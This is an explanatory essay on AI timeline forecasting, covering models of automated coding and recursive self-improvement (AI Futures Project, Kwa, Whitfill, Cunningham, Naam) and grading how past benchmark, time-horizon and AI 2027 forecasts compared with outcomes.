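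In the new model, from December 2025, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without people. The model uses METR's measurements and data on past growth in compute, but the horizon that counts as full automation of coding is a guess, as are most of the figures for research taste. The date for full automation of coding depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replaces his superexponential trend with an exponential one, the date moves from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen recently, about four months, the exponential trend gives 2030.

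For the last stage, the central estimate is that each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last, so better research taste alone would not cause an explosion. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings get shorter. Lifland moved his model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes.

Three months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a further update that year, AI Futures Project described its reliance on time horizons as a huge weakness and added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that the part of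 the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at full automation at 20x:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The wait would be 44 months if the present uplift were 1.04x, which he treats as about the lowest plausible value, and 13 months if it were 4x, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey. The wait is also proportional to the doubling time, which he based partly on such surveys and partly on colleagues' impressions.

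AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had made the estimates, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the parameters. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers stress-test influential models like these, as happens in climate science.

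### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Kwa thought the AI Futures model, with its 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. His own version, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Algorithmic efficiency S improves at a rate of:

rate of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

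L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. AI finishes those tasks so quickly that people can put all their time into the rest. At 99% automation, the remaining 1% gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. The share f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and 1/v measures how slowly it rises.

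Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, and two of them move the date most, β and 1/v. The effect of 1/v is easy to calculate if efficiency keeps growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, his starting rates, for a total of 13x:

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation | Years at 13x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000x | 2.7 |
| 2.85 | 490,000x | 5.1 |
| 4.2 | 240 million x | 7.5 |

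The top and bottom rows are the ends of Kwa's range. His full simulation, which also includes feedback and the growing difficulty of research, gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation. The feedback has a limited effect because α is about 0.21 with mid-range values, so multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research output by only 2.6, about as much as 18 months of growth in compute. Kwa also made the model deliberately conservative in other ways, and automation never reaches 100%. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He can't test the model on earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025 for the feedback to be visible.

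### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. If the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, they show, growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

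When compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, because training runs grow more slowly and researchers find better algorithms more slowly. The proportionality follows from the assumptions, while the ratio on the right is measured from OpenAI's models and spending. A partial check used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, within which the algorithms stay the same. Horizon plotted against compute was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, though it flattened slightly at the top.

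The projection takes future compute from OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the trend line. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone that still needs two doublings arrives 14 months late, and one that still needs ten arrives almost six years late. If the slight flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

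With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But this version counts only human staff, whose numbers grow 1.6x a year. If AI does much of the research and can partly replace experiments, its labour could grow much faster and offset more of the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one.

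### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* they express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if:

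a + b · c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. For example, with a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the total is 0.9, so growth gradually slows. Raising b to 0.7 brings the total to 1.1, and growth speeds up. The elasticities can change, so acceleration could start and later stop when chips, data or human judgement become the bottleneck.

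Using their estimates of the other links, Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that each extra point on the ECI must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the feedback to reach the threshold. Engineers' reports of their own speed-up suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At roughly the current pace of 15 ECI points a year, 9% a point would multiply productivity by 3.6 in a year, while 15% a point would multiply it by 8. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but they also find that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The 9% estimate depends on self-reports, which METR's trial with programmers showed can be badly wrong.

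METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show whether the threshold has been passed, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and the threshold concerns what would happen if it stopped. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the speed of progress from the threshold by using a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Progress can be fast while this number is too low for each improvement to set off a larger one, and the number can pass its critical value before anyone sees an acceleration.

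Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies heavily on data from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 60%. If that relation held, doubling the experiments would take over 1,000 times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips, so a fixed compute budget could limit their number even if AI were improving the choice of experiments. The count also doesn't measure how large or useful each experiment was.

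Naam also disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers working in parallel would make up for research getting harder. He notes that Daniel Eth and Davidson, in an illustrative model, assume twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues go further in a 2026 paper, assuming that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents helps much less on hard problems. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings a gain no larger than the last, and sometimes the gains stop.

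These results are a serious problem for the view that copies of today's AI models will produce a run of conceptual breakthroughs. They are less damaging to forecasting models that treat research as many separate projects because, as Naam accepts, output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of workers. The results also don't measure the feedback from a better AI model, since adding copies doesn't make each agent more capable.

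## How the two kinds of forecast have fared

Most of these models give dates after 2027, so nobody can check them yet. But several shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates since 2021, covering test scores, time horizons and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH, ran a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022.

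| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

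Forecasters in such contests usually mix methods, including past trends, base rates and expert opinion. On MATH they had hardly any trend to extend. The early results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which answered without writing out their reasoning. Google's Minerva, which did write out its steps, set the new record on the day the question closed, so the forecasts would have missed by much less if the deadline had been a day earlier. Chinchilla held the MMLU record, partly because its compute was better divided between parameters and training text. Forecasters could not have anticipated either change by extending the old scores, but no one forecasting from causes had registered a better prediction.

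The forecasters did only somewhat better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's follow-up, reports that the MATH score fell within Hypermind's range but the MMLU score was again far outside it. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus both did better on MMLU, even though the Hypermind forecasters predicted a month later and could have read Steinhardt's forecast. But in mid-2022 Metaculus users expected an AI to take about seven years to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems reached that standard in three.

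Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
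| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two scores jumped because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The jump moved the median forecast for FrontierMath from about 30% below the eventual outcome to about 10% above it.

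Cybench was the worst miss. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts for it had not extended the existing trend, because they thought the tasks were difficult or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous. Reasoning about causes made these forecasts worse. But extrapolation failed for revenue, where the median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion annualised and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

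Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Accuracy in predicting scores a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust.

Expert panels have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and skilled forecasters, says benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its expectations of AI's impact in 2040, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Panellists forecast by judgement and can reach the same number by different methods, so these results do not test either method.

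### METR's seven-month trend

METR's forecast is a much purer case of extrapolation. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The third column below projects forward from that hour, assuming the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. The last column gives METR's estimates, which for the first two models come from the enlarged task suite of January 2026.

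| Model | Released | Horizon on the trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours |

The trend correctly predicted continued rapid growth when many people expected a slowdown, but growth was even faster than predicted. By February 2026 the measured horizon was nearly four times the predicted one, which put progress about 14 months ahead of the trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the trend.

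Cotra had the same problem a year later. In January, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she extended the long-run trend and got a horizon of just under 20 hours for the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. About six weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at 12 hours. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

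It may never be clear whether either forecast was right. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and METR considers none of them robust. The lowest is below Cotra's 20th percentile of 15 hours, and the highest is far above her 80th percentile.

### Two causal forecasts from Ryan Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a causal reason to expect faster progress in 2025. Companies were about to scale up reinforcement learning enormously and get much larger training runs to work. He took seriously the possibility that this would bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August, though it was not his central forecast.

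It did not happen in time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress was faster, but there was no very large jump, and he suspected that o3 might have given a one-time boost. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

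That forecast soon proved too slow. METR had first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2.3 hours. Doubling that every 170 days gives just under 5 hours in February 2026, when METR measured 12. Starting from METR's later estimate for GPT-5 still gives only 7.5 hours. The eight-hour horizon arrived about six months after the date in Greenblatt's causal argument, but sooner than predicted by the trend he adopted when that argument seemed to have failed.

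*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) puts the 2025 doubling time at about 3.5 months and raises an earlier estimate of the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%. The earlier forecast was that progress would be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, on the assumption that RL had already produced its easiest gains. The new forecast is for faster progress, partly because companies were increasing their training compute.

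He also admits that he underestimated AI's horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had correctly predicted that it would be longer than on METR's suite, but he expected it to be about four times as long, and it now looked about 20 times as long. One reason is that easy checking helps after training too, because the finished model can test its own work and keep correcting it for as long as someone pays for the computation.

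Greenblatt's other causal estimate concerns AI's effect on research. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI was making overall progress about 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast at the start of April. This described the present, but thezvi reports a forecast for the year, saying that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. That forecast looks badly wrong beside METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

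His reasoning started from engineers. He thought AI tools were worth as much to OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers as working 1.6 times faster. Engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. A simple version of the calculation assumes that all research labour speeds up by 1.6x and that labour and compute have equal weight:

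pace of algorithmic progress = √1.6 ≈ 1.26x

overall pace = 1 + (0.6 to 0.8) × 0.26 ≈ 1.16x to 1.21x

To compare METR's October figures with Greenblatt's estimate, we have to separate AI's contribution from the total acceleration. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace and would have progressed at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). At the bottom of METR's plausible range, where the total acceleration is 1.3x, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x. METR also thinks AI's contribution grew during the year. Greenblatt's estimate could therefore have been about right in April, but anyone who expected the same effect to last until October was probably wrong. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

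### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario mixed causal reasoning with an extrapolation of time horizons. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario set in 2027, would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

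The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Compute grew mostly on schedule, although the AI Futures Project thought no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5.

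The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned compute, so the authors first averaged within each category. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.

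AI 2027 did worst on the effect of AI on software research, and much of the shortfall came from a change in the starting point. AI 2027 was published before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Its authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. By the revised estimate, AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. AI Futures Project says this change arguably made the grade too harsh.

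By October 2026 the same category looked quite different. AI 2027 had forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress doubled, then by Cotra's formula efficiency was improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. Without AI's 80% share of that increase, it would have been improving about 1.3 times as fast, so AI would have roughly doubled the pace of efficiency gains. That would be close to the scenario's figure and slightly ahead of its schedule, though METR's range is wide enough to allow a much smaller effect. According to thezvi, progress is several months ahead of AI 2027.

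Outside assessments have shifted in the same way. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) judged progress three and a half months after the scenario was published, when only 13% of the time to its fully self-improving AI had passed. FutureSearch (2026), which had adapted the AI 2027 models and predicted later dates, found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality after a year. It notes that the AI 2027 team moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then moved back in early 2026. Greenblatt changed his mind in the same directions at about the same times.

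### Does each method win where Erdil expects?

Erdil argued that extrapolation is more reliable for tasks AI already does passably, and that reasoning from resources is more reliable for tasks it can barely do. The table compares the main cases. The counts in the last column are rough judgements, because forecasts about the same models can hardly count as separate tests.

| Forecast | Main method | Result | Independent tests |
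|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, scores for 2022 | Mixed, with little trend to extend | Far too low on MATH, too low on MMLU, close on two | 2 or 3 |
| 2025 survey, five benchmarks | Mixed, often extrapolation | Two very close, two too low, one too high | 1 or 2 |
| METR's seven-month doubling | Extrapolation | Too slow | 1 |
| Eight-hour horizons by August 2025 | Causal | About six months too early | 1 |
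| AI 2027, predictions for 2025 | Mixed | Mostly too fast | 1 or 2, overlapping with the survey |
| AI's effect on progress, April 2026 | Causal | Possibly right then, too low by October | At most 1 |

The 2025 survey gives some support to the claim about familiar tasks. Most of its benchmarks had scores well above zero, and the median forecasts were fairly good. The worst of these forecasts came partly from ignoring a trend. But extrapolation was much less accurate for time horizons, even though progress on them was also well under way.

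The two methods can be compared directly on their forecasts of the time horizon for August 2025. The trend gave 1.7 hours, and Greenblatt forecast eight. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2.3 hours, 1.3 times the trend's figure, while Greenblatt's was 3.5 times too high, so extrapolation was much more accurate. METR later raised its estimate to 3.6 hours. That is about 2.1 times the trend's figure, and Greenblatt's is 2.2 times the new estimate, so the two errors are almost equal. METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons, would reduce the trend's error relative to Greenblatt's.

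The MATH forecasts show how far off predictions for a new task can be when nearly all past scores are low. Nobody made a competing causal forecast, so we can't tell whether causal reasoning would have done better. FrontierMath allows a small comparison. In May 2025 the writer of Epoch AI's review had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%. The order of difficulty was different for models than for people, and models could sometimes guess an answer without a proper argument. This is evidence against forecasting from difficulty, but Erdil had in mind a different calculation, based on the data and computation a task requires.

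Greenblatt's two errors about RL suggest that causal reasoning has a more limited use. It was useful for identifying a cause of faster progress and the kind of task that would benefit most, neither of which the seven-month trend could show, but it was poor at predicting when the effect would arrive and how large it would be. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, but the company had the advantage of knowing its own compute and training recipe.

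### Why the record is so hard to read

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the two methods. Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves comes closest, but it only compared extrapolations with each other. In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of, say, 80% happen about that often. Their example of unstable forecasts is that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years, to 2047, between two large expert surveys held a year apart.

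A large number of forecasters doesn't help much with this. In the 2025 survey, 70% of the 130 usable intervals for Cybench contained the outcome, compared with the 80% that good calibration requires. But all 130 were about a single number, and one surprising model could have made most of them right or wrong together. Several benchmarks are also less informative than they seem, because the same few models set most of the records. If forecast errors on n benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent tests when estimating the average error:

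effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), the answer is 1.3.

Many authors also grade their own forecasts and choose when to do it. Greenblatt had said in advance that GPT-5's release would be a good time to reassess his, but Cotra reviewed hers ten months early because Opus 4.6 had surprised her. Reviews prompted by a surprise probably exaggerate how wrong forecasts usually are. Even careful authors can find it hard to judge whether a forecast was right. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra says she had decided that AI had disproved her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

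Forecasts can be ambiguous even when the grader is an outsider with no conflict of interest. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it counts three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which doesn't test the essay's forecast of capabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast will be hard to grade too, because people could easily disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

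Benchmarks can also change while a forecast is open. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey year, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Such changes could make an otherwise accurate forecast wrong.

In a better test, forecasters would publish a trend forecast and a causal forecast of the same score before a model is trained, and someone else would grade them. The causal forecasters would also state how much compute and data they expected the model to use. If their forecast was wrong, the grader could tell whether they had misjudged those inputs or the relation between inputs and results. AI Futures Project says most of its own uncertainty is about that relation. The grader would need the developer's records to check the inputs.
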